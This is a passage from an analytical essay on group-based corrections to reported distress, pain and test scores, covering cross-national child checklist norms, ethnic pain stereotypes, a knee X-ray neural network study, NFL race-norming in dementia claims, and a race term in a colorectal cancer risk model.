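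Norwegian children had fewer behavioural disorders than British children, and their parents reported these about as fully as British parents did. Emotional disorders were equally common in the two countries, but Norwegian parents gave affected children much lower scores than British parents did and were only about half as likely to see a serious problem. Teachers' scores showed the same pattern. Norway's low average therefore reflected both fewer behavioural disorders and underreporting of emotional ones.

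These results don't show whether the same is true in other countries. The Norwegian sample came from one city, and fewer than half of the invited families took part in the interviews, although those who declined had similar questionnaire scores. The interview also relied on what parents noticed and were willing to describe, so it may have missed some underreporting.

If the same holds for the Child Behavior Checklist, one norm group can't suit Norway. ASEBA assigns a society to a group by its mean Total Problems score, then uses that group's norms on every scale. Norwegian parents' ratings fall in Group 1, which lowers the cut-offs for both anxiety and aggression. The lower anxiety cut-off helps to find children whose parents understate their anxiety, but the lower aggression cut-off has no such justification and would flag some children who would not count as cases in Britain. The two kinds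 of problem therefore seem to need different treatment in Norway because, as the first section explained, underreporting and better health call for opposite corrections.

Evidence from more countries also fits a mixture. In *Cross-national differences in questionnaires do not necessarily reflect comparable differences*, Goodman, Heiervang and colleagues (2011) combined data on 29,225 children in Bangladesh, Brazil, Britain, India, Norway, Russia and Yemen. Interviews put the share with a mental disorder at between 2.2 per cent in the Indian sample and 17.1 per cent in the Russian one. Nine ways of estimating these shares from questionnaires explained between 8 and 56 per cent of the variation in them, and an estimate from parents' total scores explained 29 per cent. The analysis compared only twenty populations, ten of them British, so the percentages of variation explained are imprecise,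 but questionnaire averages were clearly an unreliable guide to disorder.

This supports critics of direct comparisons between countries, but also the objection to separate norms. If India and Russia each set a cut-off at the 93rd percentile of their own children's scores, both would flag about 7 per cent of children. That would be about three times the share with a disorder in the Indian sample and less than half the share in the Russian sample.

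Goodman and colleagues had earlier found that, within Britain, average scores predicted disorder without bias across ethnic groups and richer and poorer areas. Norms that raised the cut-off in poor British areas would therefore hide real disorder.

Interviews are useful for such comparisons only if researchers conduct them in the same way. ASEBA describes a review of interview studies in which the share of children with a diagnosis ranged from 1.8 per cent in India to 50.6 per cent in the United States. The studies differed too much in the disorders they covered and the people they interviewed to support firm conclusions about the children.

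Some of the differences between societies may come from survey methods rather than from distress or reporting habits. In the 31-society data, home interviews tended to produce the highest scores and postal surveys the lowest, and societies with higher response rates had somewhat higher averages. The Puerto Rican researchers interviewed at home and reached 92 per cent of their sample, while the Norwegian survey was postal and had a 45 per cent response rate. Survey methods can't explain all the differences, since Japan and China had low scores despite response rates above 90 per cent. One suggested explanation for these two countries is a reluctance to lose face, but scores in Hong Kong were high and those in Taiwan, Thailand and Korea were not especially low.

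A society's norm group can also depend on who fills in the form. In ASEBA's 2023 list, Bulgaria is in Group 1 for teachers' ratings, Group 2 for parents' and Group 3 for children's own. This pattern is hard to explain just by saying that Bulgarian children have many or few problems, though they may behave differently at school and at home.

Groups within a society can also differ. *Parents’ perception of adolescents’ difficulties and impact of problems*, a study of sixteen districts in Nepal, found that Hindu "low caste" parents reported higher Total Problems scores than parents from indigenous and ethnic minority groups. Parents' answers to direct questions about their children's difficulties and the effects on daily life did not differ between the groups. The study doesn't show whether the higher scores reflect more distress, but national norms would apply the same cut-off to all these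 families.

### Immigrant families with two sets of norms

For children of immigrants and refugees, the software can compare one score with two sets of norms. ASEBA's *Multicultural Applications* gives the example of a clinician who compares an immigrant parent's ratings with the norms of the home society and then with those of the host society, to see whether the child is in the clinical range on either or both. The clinician chooses which norms to use and, if the home society has none, can use those of another society that seems relevant or the standard set.

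A child can be a case by the norms of the country they live in but not by those of their country of origin, or the reverse. Parents' ratings from Algeria fall in Group 3 and those from France in Group 2. On the approximate cut-offs above, an Algerian child in France who scores 60 is therefore a case by French norms but not by Algerian ones, while a Japanese child in the United States who scores 42 is a case by Japanese norms but not by American ones.

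The right choice of norms depends on why the societies' scores differ and whether this parent is typical of her home society. If Algerian parents tend to report more problems than French parents for the same behaviour, and this mother does too, the Algerian norms are better. If Algerian children score high because they have more problems, using those norms could leave her child without help. If she has lived in France for twenty years, she may judge children much as her French neighbours do. The software cannot tell these cases apart.

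Research on immigrant parents doesn't support a general rule either. In *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports*, Runge and Soellner (2022) asked 77 parents of Turkish origin and 116 native German parents, matched on characteristics such as education, to imagine their own child behaving as described in six short texts. Everyone read the same texts, so differences in the children's actual behaviour could not directly affect the ratings. The Turkish-origin parents rated aggression and similar behaviour as more serious than the German parents did, but the groups did not differ on anxiety or sadness. Parents' ratings from Turkey are in Group 2 and those from Germany in Group 1, so home norms would raise the cut-off for both kinds of problem. The study gives some support for a higher cut-off for aggression but none for anxiety. However, it measured how serious parents thought the behaviour was, which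 may not match how often they would report it on a checklist.

Runge and Soellner found that the value parents placed on obedience, or on collectivist goals, statistically accounted for the difference between the groups. A clinician could therefore ask a mother how serious she thinks her son's behaviour is, and why, instead of inferring her view from her country of birth. Runge and Soellner also cite a Dutch study in which ethnic-minority parents saw their children's behaviour as less of a problem than did majority parents whose children had equally high scores. The minority parents may have been readier to report problems, or may have reported them as accurately as the majority parents but worried less.

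No published study appears to have compared referrals made under home norms with referrals made under host norms. The nearest evidence is on which children get treatment. In the Norwegian sample, 13 per cent of children with only an emotional disorder had ever been in contact with specialist mental health services, compared with 41 per cent of those with behavioural disorders. In Britain, 24 and 28 per cent had been in contact in the past year alone. Heiervang and colleagues thought this far from conclusive, but it is what one would expect if some Norwegian children went without help because adults treated their worries as normal. A Norwegian family in Britain could also miss out on help if a clinic used only British norms.

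When the two sets of norms disagree, the clinician can find out more about the child before deciding. ASEBA's software can show the parent's ratings beside a teacher's and, if the child is old enough, the child's own. A longer conversation with the same parent may help even more. The Norwegian parents who had given anxious children low scores on the questionnaire described the symptoms well enough for a diagnosis when an interviewer asked about them in detail.

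## Ethnic generalisations about pain and a test on knee X-rays

Nurses and doctors can also adjust a report in their heads, without software or a published cut-off. A table in the Pearson textbook *Nursing: A Concept-Based Approach to Learning* shows the kind of generalisation they might use. The table, titled "Cultural Differences in Response to Pain", caused an outcry on social media in October 2017. According to the New Straits Times (2017), it described Jews as people who "may be vocal and demand assistance", and Black people as often reporting "higher pain intensity than other cultures". It also said that Muslims might thank Allah for pain instead of asking for medicine. Another entry, which Harper's reprinted in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2018), suggested that Chinese patients may not ask for medication because they don't want to take the nurse away from a more important task.

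Pearson apologised, removed the page from current and future editions and looked for ways to recall printed copies. In a statement in Mic's *Pearson issues apology for publishing racist theories about treating pain*, it still maintained that cultural attitudes towards pain are an important topic in medical training.

A nurse who relied on the table would adjust some reports up and others down. She might offer a painkiller to a Chinese patient who hadn't asked for one, and take a Jewish patient's complaints less seriously. She couldn't tell from the entry on Black patients which way to adjust, because it leaves unclear whether they have more pain or report it more readily. Onyx Moore, whose Facebook post started the criticism, asked what happens if a Black Muslim comes in. The table's entries would lead the nurse to expect both high pain reports and silence from this patient.

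### From a veterans' hospital to the textbook

The best-known source for such generalisations is "Cultural Components in Responses to Pain" (1952) by the anthropologist Mark Zborowski. He interviewed about a hundred people, most of them patients in pain at a veterans' hospital in New York. The *Guide to Pain Management in Low-Resource Settings* describes how he compared patients of Italian, Irish and Jewish origin with "Old Americans", who were US-born, white and mostly Protestant. The Old Americans were the most stoical.

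Zborowski's findings, summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Pain and Disability* (1987), a report on chronic pain for the American disability system, were subtler than the textbook's. Italian and Jewish patients both expressed pain openly, but the Italian patients seemed more concerned with the pain itself and the Jewish patients with what it meant for their future health. A painkiller might therefore calm one patient, while another who complained just as loudly might need an explanation of the diagnosis. But Zborowski had no separate measure of how much pain each patient felt, so his interviews couldn't show that any group overreported or underreported it.

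Doctors have a long history of ranking ethnic groups by their sensitivity to pain, and Bourke (2014), in *Pain Sensitivity*, found that the rankings were often contradictory. Nineteenth-century writers claimed that Black people felt little pain and that Jews and southern Europeans felt too much or lacked self-control, and they treated both as signs of inferiority. As late as 1959, the *British Medical Journal* reported on 403 dental patients in Melbourne whose reactions to pain supposedly increased with the darkness of their eyes. One doctor wrote in to say that, as a student, he had made his work easier by choosing blue-eyed, fair-haired children for painful dressings.

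Later research is mixed. The Institute of Medicine concluded that pain thresholds, the points at which people first feel a stimulus as painful, don't differ much between cultures, though reactions to pain do. But The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes laboratory studies in which African American participants tolerated heat, cold and restricted blood flow less well on average than white participants. In one study, a weaker electric shock was also enough to trigger their automatic withdrawal reflex. That reflex doesn't depend on what people say, so reporting habits are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

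The size of a group difference can also depend on the questionnaire. *Pain Perception in Latino vs. Caucasian and Male vs. Female Patients* compared 50 Latino and 50 white patients during the same painful stimulus. At its peak, the Latino patients gave higher ratings on a five-point scale. On a visual analogue scale, where people mark their pain on a line, the averages were 3.5 and 2.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also rated eleven descriptions of the pain almost identically. A correction based on the five-point scale could therefore be wrong for the same patients on another form.

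Even on one measure, a group's tendency may not be stable. Bourke describes a 1960 experiment in which Jewish women tolerated much more pain after researchers told them that Jews were worse than non-Jews at withstanding it. Protestant women did the same after hearing that Christians tolerated less pain than Jews. The experiment measured endurance rather than reports of pain, but it suggests that a published generalisation about a group could change the behaviour it describes.

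The Institute of Medicine thought that cultural knowledge could help doctors decide what to ask, but that it was "never appropriate for prediction in individual instances". It gave the example of doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital who mistook the open emotion of Italian patients for psychiatric symptoms. Knowing more about Italian culture would have helped them. Variation within groups makes predictions about individuals weaker, but doesn't quite justify the word "never". The stronger objection is that, without a separate measure of pain, nobody knew whether a patient's ethnicity should raise or lower the estimate of their pain.

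### False beliefs about Black patients

Some clinicians expect Black patients to feel less pain than white patients, which is the opposite of what the laboratory studies found. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (2016), Kelly Hoffman and colleagues asked 222 white medical students and residents about fifteen statements on biological differences between Black and white people, eleven of them false. Half thought at least one of the false statements was possibly, probably or definitely true. For example, about 40 per cent of first-year students and 25 per cent of residents thought Black people have thicker skin.

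The participants also read about a Black patient and a white patient, one with a kidney stone and the other with a broken leg. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. Those who held more of the false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended treatment less accurately for the Black patient. Those who held few or none rated the Black patient's pain somewhat higher, and their recommendations were equally accurate for both. The patients were fictional, and the study can't show that the beliefs caused the ratings. But a clinician who expects Black patients to feel less pain has an apparent reason to discount their reports.

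Similar ideas survive in European hospitals. Pérez Rosal, Faber and Williams (2025), in *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany*, describe a mock diagnosis that some German staff give to patients, often women from Mediterranean or immigrant families, who they think exaggerate their pain. They also quote a politician, Mirrianne Mahn, who said a doctor told her in hospital that Black people could tolerate pain better. Staff who believe that patients exaggerate their pain, or feel less of it, have a reason to give them less pain relief. Pérez Rosal and colleagues drew on interviews and earlier literature, so they couldn't estimate how often this happens. *Health and Humanities and Social Sciences Professionals' Perceptions* (2026), an interview study, describes the French and Swiss versions of the label as a cause of misdiagnosis.

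### Knee pain at the same X-ray grade

The best test of such a generalisation concerns osteoarthritis of the knee, which affects about a tenth of Americans over 60. Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients. Radiologists grade the disease from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and a large gap in pain remains between Black and white patients with the same grade. A doctor who trusted the grade could conclude that Black patients exaggerate. Researchers had more often suggested that stress or isolation makes the same damage hurt more, in which case the pain is real but its cause is partly outside the knee.

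In January 2021, a team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago, Berkeley and Microsoft published a test of another possibility, that the grade misses some of the disease. Doctors had developed the grade decades earlier in white British populations. The team used data on 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Over four years, these patients had repeated X-rays and answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it. Their answers were combined into a score from 0 to 100. Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain on average than the others, 97 per cent of whom were white.

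The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients to predict the reported pain in a knee from the X-ray alone, without the patient's race or income. They tested it on 1,295 other patients, 16 per cent of whom were Black, by comparing people whose X-rays had the same network score. If the score reflected painful damage that the grade missed, and this damage was more common in Black patients, the gap in reported pain should shrink.

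| Groups compared | Gap in reported pain | Gap at the same radiologist's grade | Gap at the same network score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

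The network accounted for 43 per cent of the racial gap (95 per cent confidence interval 33 to 56). In the fifth of observations that also had an MRI scan, radiologists' readings of the scans accounted for only 2 per cent of the gap, so the problem wasn't just that X-rays show too little.

When the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. This is probably because some painful features are more common in Black patients' knees, so a network trained without those knees has fewer examples of the features to learn from.

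### What subtracting the gap would have removed

Suppose a clinic had decided that patients with the same grade should report the same pain, and had subtracted 9.7 points from every Black patient's score. According to the network's figures, 3.6 of those points reflected differences visible in the X-rays, so the clinic would have removed evidence of real disease from the patients' records. Its data would then have shown equal pain at equal grades, and nobody would have had a reason to look for what the grade missed.

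Subtracting 9.7 points from every Black patient's score would also have been a poor way to judge individuals' pain. Scores in the whole dataset had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so race explained only about 6 per cent of their variance. Black patients reported severe pain in 58 per cent of observations, against 38 per cent for all patients. A Black patient with mild pain would have lost as many points as one with severe pain. Refusing to believe patients' reports of pain may also wrong them, even if it doesn't lead to worse treatment.

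Pain reports alone can't show why two groups' scores differ, but the knee study shows that outside evidence can mislead too. The radiologist's grade doesn't depend on what patients say, but it explained so little of the gap in pain scores that it made Black patients' reports look unreliable. Before using such a measure to judge whether a group's pain reports are accurate, researchers need to know that it detects disease as well in that group as in others.

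### Limits of the X-ray test

The network left more than half of the gap, 6.1 points, unexplained. The rest may come from damage that X-rays don't show, from stress that worsens pain, or from differences in how people use the scale. The study can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that Black patients report pain exactly as white patients do.

The network was also trained on patients' pain reports, which makes the test partly circular. If Black patients did overreport pain, and their X-rays also differed in some harmless way, such as bone density, the network might learn to treat that difference as a sign of pain. Their overreporting would then look like disease.

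Several of the team's results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The network's score still predicted pain after the researchers accounted for race, income and education, and within each group it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did. It also predicted, though only slightly, which knees would later get a worse grade, which is useful evidence because the grade doesn't depend on the patient's account. The network trained without Black patients can't have learned from their reports, yet it still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap. This is a more cautious estimate of the knee's contribution to the gap than 43 per cent.

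Later research has made the circularity harder to dismiss. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, though doctors can't see how. For *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Brandon Hill and colleagues used knee X-rays from the same collection as the 2021 team to train networks that predicted, better than chance, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knees don't show what people eat or drink, so the networks must have picked up indirect clues, such as which clinic took the image. The 2021 team had partly guarded against this by testing their networks on clinics not seen in training. In those tests, the share of the racial gap that the networks accounted for fell to 31 per cent on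 average, compared with 7 per cent for the grade.

The network also can't replace an individual's report. Its score explained only 16 per cent of the variance in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the grade. This was enough to study average differences between groups, but knowing the score reduces the typical error in guessing the pain in one knee by only about 8 per cent. Two people with the same score can easily be in very different amounts of pain. The researchers couldn't say which features of the knee the network was using.

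The researchers suggested that doctors use the network's score as an aid alongside patients' reports. To see how this might affect knee replacements, they counted a knee as potentially eligible for surgery if the patient reported severe pain and the X-ray showed severe disease. When they used the network's score instead of the grade to define severe disease, the eligible share of Black patients' knees rose from 11 to 22 per cent. The rule was the same for every patient, and the total number of knees classed as severely diseased didn't change. They called this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons made their decisions or on whether the additional patients would have benefited.

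## Race norms in the American football dementia claims

For several years, a group norm helped determine which retired American football players received money for dementia. The norm was used to adjust scores on cognitive tests, such as naming animals, rather than distress reports. But the players' claims show how a group norm can affect individuals when money depends on it.

### One raw score under two norms

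Retired players began suing the National Football League (NFL) in 2011, accusing it of hiding the link between concussions and brain damage. The league denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2013 to pay players who had certain diagnoses, including dementia. A court approved the settlement in 2015.

A player who claimed for dementia had to show that his mental abilities had declined, so the clinician needed an estimate of what they had been before. Cyril Smith, a lawyer for two of the players, described the procedure in *Brief in Support of Motion for Relief Under Article XXVII* (2020). The clinician first rated the man's earlier ability as below average, average or above average, using a word-reading test, demographic information or both. The man then took tests in five areas, and the clinician converted each raw score to a T-score:

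T-score = 50 + 10 × (raw score − comparison group's mean) ÷ comparison group's standard deviation

A T-score of 50 is average, and 30 is two standard deviations below average. To receive an award, a player had to score below his expected level in at least two of the five areas, one of them attention, planning or memory. The gap had to be about 1.7 to 1.8 standard deviations for early dementia, or 2 for moderate dementia.

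The comparison group usually matched the player's age, sex, education and race. Many clinicians used the Heaton norms, which the neuropsychologist Robert Heaton designed in the early 1990s with separate norms for Black and white Americans. Heaton's Black comparison group had lower average scores, so the same raw score gave a Black man a higher T-score and made him look less impaired.

WHYY's *NFL families seek to end ‘race-norming’ in $1B settlement* gives three of one player's raw scores and their conversions under both norms. The percentiles below assume that scores follow a bell curve.

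| Test | Raw score | T-score, white norm | T-score, Black norm | Percentile, white norm | Percentile, Black norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter-number sequencing | 19 | 42 | 46 | 21st | 34th |
| Naming animals | 15 | 35 | 41 | 7th | 18th |
| Block design | 51 | 53 | 60 | 62nd | 84th |

The player's score for naming animals was 1.5 standard deviations below average by the white norm but 0.9 below by the Black norm. His full set of 24 scores indicated early dementia in processing speed under either norm. In language, they indicated moderate dementia under the white norm and no impairment under the Black norm. Because an award required impairment in two areas, a white man with these scores would have received an award for early dementia, worth more than $400,000 on average, while a Black man would have received nothing.

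Race could also count twice. Some formulas for estimating a player's earlier ability included race, and a player with a lower estimate had to do worse on the later tests to count as impaired.

### The lawsuit and the end of race norms

Kevin Henry played for the Pittsburgh Steelers for eight years. A first evaluation in 2017 found impairment in three areas, but his claim failed on the ground that the clinician had used the wrong norms. In 2019 a second clinician adjusted his scores for race and other factors, and found no qualifying impairment. According to Smith's brief, a one-point difference on a single test would have changed the result in each of two areas.

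Najeh Davenport's doctor declined to use race norms and found impairment in two areas. Davenport received notice of an award, and the NFL appealed. It recalculated Davenport's scores with the Heaton norms and found no impairment in any area. In August 2020 two legal scholars acting for the court decided that the settlement did not require race norms, but that the doctor had to explain why he hadn't used them.

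Henry and Davenport sued the league days later. Judge Anita Brody dismissed their suit in March 2021 because they had not opted out of the settlement, but wrote in her *Order* (2021) of the same day that she "remains concerned about the race-norming issue". She sent the parties to mediation. The NFL promised in June to end the practice and reached an agreement with the players' lawyers in October. Brody approved it on 4 March 2022, as Bloomberg Law reported in *NFL Settlement of Race-Norming Claims Gets Final Approval* (2022).

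The league shared responsibility for the race norms. In *How 'race-norming' was built into the NFL concussion settlement*, Hobson (2021) found that both sides in the settlement had negotiated terms under which race would affect payments, though both later blamed the doctors. In 2017 the league and the lawyers for the players as a whole also wrote a confidential guide recommending the full demographic correction.

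### Results of the rescoring

In August 2022 the claims administrator published results for the first 646 Black men under the new scoring. Nearly half now qualified for benefits, but fewer than one in ten won a dementia award. The Associated Press's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022), on the league's website, counts 61 men with dementia awards, while the version of the same story in The Philadelphia Inquirer counts 51. In both versions, nearly 250 others with milder impairment qualified for up to $35,000 of further testing and treatment.

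These men had better prospects than most Black claimants because they had already met the settlement's other conditions. More than half still got nothing, although the Associated Press wrote that they would have qualified if they had been white. Either that isn't true of all of them, or the new scoring is stricter than the old white norms. It may be stricter, because the agreement banned race norms "whether Black or White" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021) instead of scoring everyone as white.

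Race norms were only one obstacle to payment. By March 2022 the settlement had paid just three in ten dementia claims. The Los Angeles Times' *New rules approved to end race-norming in NFL concussion testing and payouts* describes a Black player who died at 57 with advanced brain disease and whose widow's claim would have failed even under the new rules.

A similar dispute arose over the NFL's disability plans, which are separate from the concussion settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-NFL Players Allege Race-Norming in League Disability Plan* (2023) reports that Stacey Bailey and Eric Curry sued in September 2023, alleging that race norms had reduced their benefits. In June 2021, the plans had told doctors to stop using the norms, but they had not rescored earlier decisions.

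On 29 May 2026 the parties asked a court to approve a deal that would require the plans to rescore non-white players' tests dating back to 2012 by race-neutral methods, according to Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026). The plans denied wrongdoing, and the filing did not include an estimate of how many players would benefit. Judge Julie Rubin granted preliminary approval on 1 June and set the final hearing for 16 September, the players' lawyers announced in Beasley Allen's *NFL Players’ Disability Class Case Receives Preliminary Approval* (2026).

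### The case for race norms

The league said demographic adjustments were meant to ensure fair treatment (Insurance Journal, 2020). This is a serious argument in a clinic, because poor schooling and poverty lower test scores even in people without brain disease, and Black Americans have experienced more of both. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* points out that a person can score average for their background and still look abnormal by a national norm. A doctor who used the white norm for everyone could therefore diagnose dementia in healthy Black patients.

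A simplified example shows the benefits and drawbacks of using the Black norm. Suppose 1,000 Black former players take a single test, and 100 of them have dementia, which lowers a T-score by 15 points. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and a man counts as impaired if his T-score is 33 or less. The Black norm gives each man a T-score 5 points higher than the white norm would.

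| Black players' ability before football | Norm | Healthy men counted as impaired, of 900 | Men with dementia found, of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points below white players' | White | 104 | 62 |
| 5 points below white players' | Black | 40 | 42 |
| Same as white players' | White | 40 | 42 |
| Same as white players' | Black | 13 | 24 |

If Black players started 5 points lower than white players, the Black norm gives them the same error rates as white players. Compared with the white norm, it prevents 64 false diagnoses among healthy men but misses 20 more men with dementia. If both groups started at the same level, the white norm gives equal error rates, and only 24 of the 100 men with dementia are eligible under the Black norm.

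A clinician can't tell from a low score after a football career which of these is true, just as a clinician can't tell from a low distress report whether someone is reticent or well. Jennifer Manly, a neuropsychologist working for Davenport's lawyers, argued that Black and white players may resemble each other more than they resemble the people in the norm samples. Heaton's Black sample came entirely from San Diego.

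There is some evidence on the other side. *Interactive Effects of Racial Identity and Repetitive Head Impacts on Cognitive Function* compared 27 Black and 41 white former players with symptoms, and the Black men averaged 8 points lower on a test of basic academic skills. The sample was small, but the gap suggests that the two groups may have differed in schooling. Even so, a clinician who has a man's own reading score has less need to infer his schooling from his race.

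### Why the same norm can help a patient and harm a claimant

In the first scenario, the Black norm benefits a healthy Black man in a clinic by making a false diagnosis of dementia less likely. His doctor can also consider brain scans, his history and what his family has noticed before deciding what a borderline score means.

In the settlement, low scores qualified players for payment, and fixed cut-offs left little room for other evidence. Avoiding the 64 errors would mostly have saved the NFL money, while the 20 additional missed cases would have left ill men without compensation. Brody had removed the cap on the fund, so an undeserved award to one player did not reduce the money for others, though the league could still object to paying healthy men. But an equally accurate adjustment that protects the patient in a clinic mainly protects the payer in a compensation scheme.

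The publisher of some of the tests had warned in its manual that race-based norms could push minority examinees' scores above a cut-off and deprive them of services they needed. The two legal scholars quoted the manual in Davenport's case.

The right norm also depends on what a scheme pays for. Freedman and Manly distinguish using a test to diagnose acquired impairment from using it to describe what someone can do in everyday life. The concussion settlement paid for decline, so it needed some estimate of earlier ability. A scheme that pays people because they can no longer manage their work or their money has much less reason to adjust for background, since those tasks are no easier for someone who started with a lower score.

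Race norms can also harm patients in clinics by delaying a diagnosis. In Good Morning America's *Neuropsychologists call for elimination of race-norming in clinical tests*, a professional academy of neuropsychologists acknowledges that unrepresentative norms can cause diagnostic errors, and supports new methods that do not use race as a proxy for environment.

### Alternatives to race norms

A race-neutral norm stops identical scores from being treated differently by race, a practice Congress had already banned for job tests in 1991. It doesn't solve the original problem, because a man with poor schooling may still look impaired when he isn't, and an exceptionally able man may decline a great deal before his score looks low.

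Information about the individual can reduce both errors. Dotson (2008) noted that norms based on reading level, a proxy for quality of education, may be more accurate than race norms that correct only for years of schooling. Leigh (2020) reports in *‘Race Norming’ Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia* that Katherine Possin, a neuropsychologist, proposed considering many more factors, including language, parents' education, occupation and early hardship. Possin wanted clinicians to weigh these with a patient's history and changes in behaviour, instead of feeding scores into a formula. This approach would be harder to apply consistently to thousands of contested claims, and clinicians' judgements can also be biased.

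A fund can also be generous to everyone. In the WHYY article, Ken Feinberg, who has overseen many large compensation funds, describes addressing unequal compensation by giving all claimants the highest amount, the one for white men. A dementia fund could similarly use one lenient cut-off for all players. It would pay more healthy men but miss fewer ill ones, and race would not determine which ones it missed.

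### What a high distress score brings

The effect of adjusting a distress report also depends on what the score is for. If a clinic adds 2 points to every father's depression score, the fathers who didn't need them may get an unnecessary phone call. If the scores went to an insurer setting premiums or a court deciding custody, the extra points could raise those fathers' premiums or reduce their time with their children. Subtracting points from a group with a reputation for exaggerating might spare some of its members needless treatment, but in a compensation claim it would also reduce payments to honest claimants. A clinic that adjusts scores should keep the originals, and anyone who uses the scores for another purpose should start from those.

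Claimants sometimes have a reason to exaggerate, but a group adjustment can't identify which of them are exaggerating. Under the football settlement, each man took validity tests, which are meant to detect people who perform badly on purpose. A report of sadness is harder to check this way because it has no right answer. The players' assessments included mood and personality questionnaires, but the settlement left those scores out of the payment formula.

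## A race term in a cancer risk score

The best evidence that group membership can improve a prediction about one person comes from cancer screening, where researchers can check predictions against who later becomes ill. Doctors often use scores to estimate a patient's risk of a disease, and some of these scores have a race term, meaning they use the patient's race as an input. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warned that many race terms may direct attention and resources towards white patients, and medical societies have since dropped several of them. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, describe a colorectal cancer score for which dropping race could instead reduce the number of Black patients recommended for screening.

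Such a score typically includes family history, meaning whether a parent, brother or sister has had the disease. Earlier American studies had found that white patients' family histories are better known and better documented than those of other patients. A Black patient who reports no affected relative may have none or may not know of one. A score that ignores race gives this answer the same weight for everyone, so it may underestimate the Black patient's risk.

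### Family history and cancer in 77,836 people

Zink and colleagues used the Southern Community Cohort Study, which enrolled people in twelve southeastern US states from 2002 to 2009, mostly at community health centres. They analysed participants aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer.

| | 53,805 Black participants | 24,031 white participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
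| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for a reported family history, allowing for age | 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29) | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.38) |

Among white participants of the same age, those who reported an affected relative had 1.74 times the odds of cancer of those who did not. Among Black participants, reporting an affected relative made no detectable difference to the odds.

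The researchers then built two models to predict cancer within ten years. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The race-blind model used only these inputs. The race-adjusted model had two more terms, one that changed the odds for every Black participant and one that changed the weight of family history for Black participants. The table shows the resulting odds for people whose other inputs are the same. In each row, the odds for white participants who reported no affected relative are set to 1.

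| Model | White, none reported | White, relative reported | Black, none reported | Black, relative reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race-blind | 1 | 1.26 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Race-adjusted | 1 | 1.80 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The race-blind model underestimated cancer risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants, and the race-adjusted model came closer for both. Black participants made up 66.1 per cent of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4 per cent under the race-adjusted one. They made up 69.1 per cent of the cohort and, going by the ten-year rates, about 72 per cent of those who developed cancer. The race-blind model therefore placed a smaller share of Black participants than of white participants in the higher-risk half, even though Black participants had the higher cancer rate.

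The race-adjusted model was barely better than the race-blind model at predicting which Black participants would get cancer. Given one Black participant who developed cancer and one who didn't, the race-blind model assigned the first a higher risk 60.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for the race-adjusted model. For white participants, the figure rose from 61.2 to 61.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding race mainly changed how many Black people the model selected and had little effect on which ones.

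### Shifting a score and reweighting an input

The first race term shifts the whole score by the same amount for every member of a group, as a lower depression cut-off does for fathers. The second changes how much one input counts. A small example shows that a shift can't correct for an input that is less informative in one group.

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people. In each group, 1,000 people have a close relative with the cancer and a 4 per cent risk of getting it, while everyone else has a 2 per cent risk. Group A's family history records are all correct. In group B, 500 of the 1,000 have no family history on record, and 500 other people have one recorded by mistake, perhaps because a relative had a different cancer.

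| | A, history recorded | A, blank | B, history recorded | B, blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual average risk | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| One model for both groups | 3.5% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Model with the best shift for group B | 3.5% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Model with a separate weight for group B | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.1% |

The best shift is zero, because both groups have the same average risk of 2.2 per cent. Subtracting half a percentage point from everyone in group B would correct the estimates for the 1,000 people with a recorded history but make them wrong for the 9,000 without one. A separate weight corrects all four estimates.

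Distress questionnaires can have the same problem. The Edinburgh scale's crying item, for example, arguably needs a different weight for men, and lowering the cut-off for fathers doesn't change that weight. Some signs of depression in people's language also seem to be less informative for Black Americans than for white Americans.

The example also casts some doubt on Zink and colleagues' explanation of their results, which emphasised underreporting. When few people have a family history, missing entries alone do little to weaken the record as a predictor of risk. Without the 500 mistaken entries, a recorded history in group B would again mean a 4 per cent risk and a blank one 2.1 per cent, almost the same as in group A. Suppose that an affected relative really multiplies a Black participant's odds of cancer by 1.74, and that everyone who reported one was right. Underreporting could then lower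 the odds ratio even to 1.29, the top of the confidence interval, only if about 47 per cent of the Black participants who reported no affected relative actually had one. That is hard to believe when only 8.4 per cent of white participants reported one.

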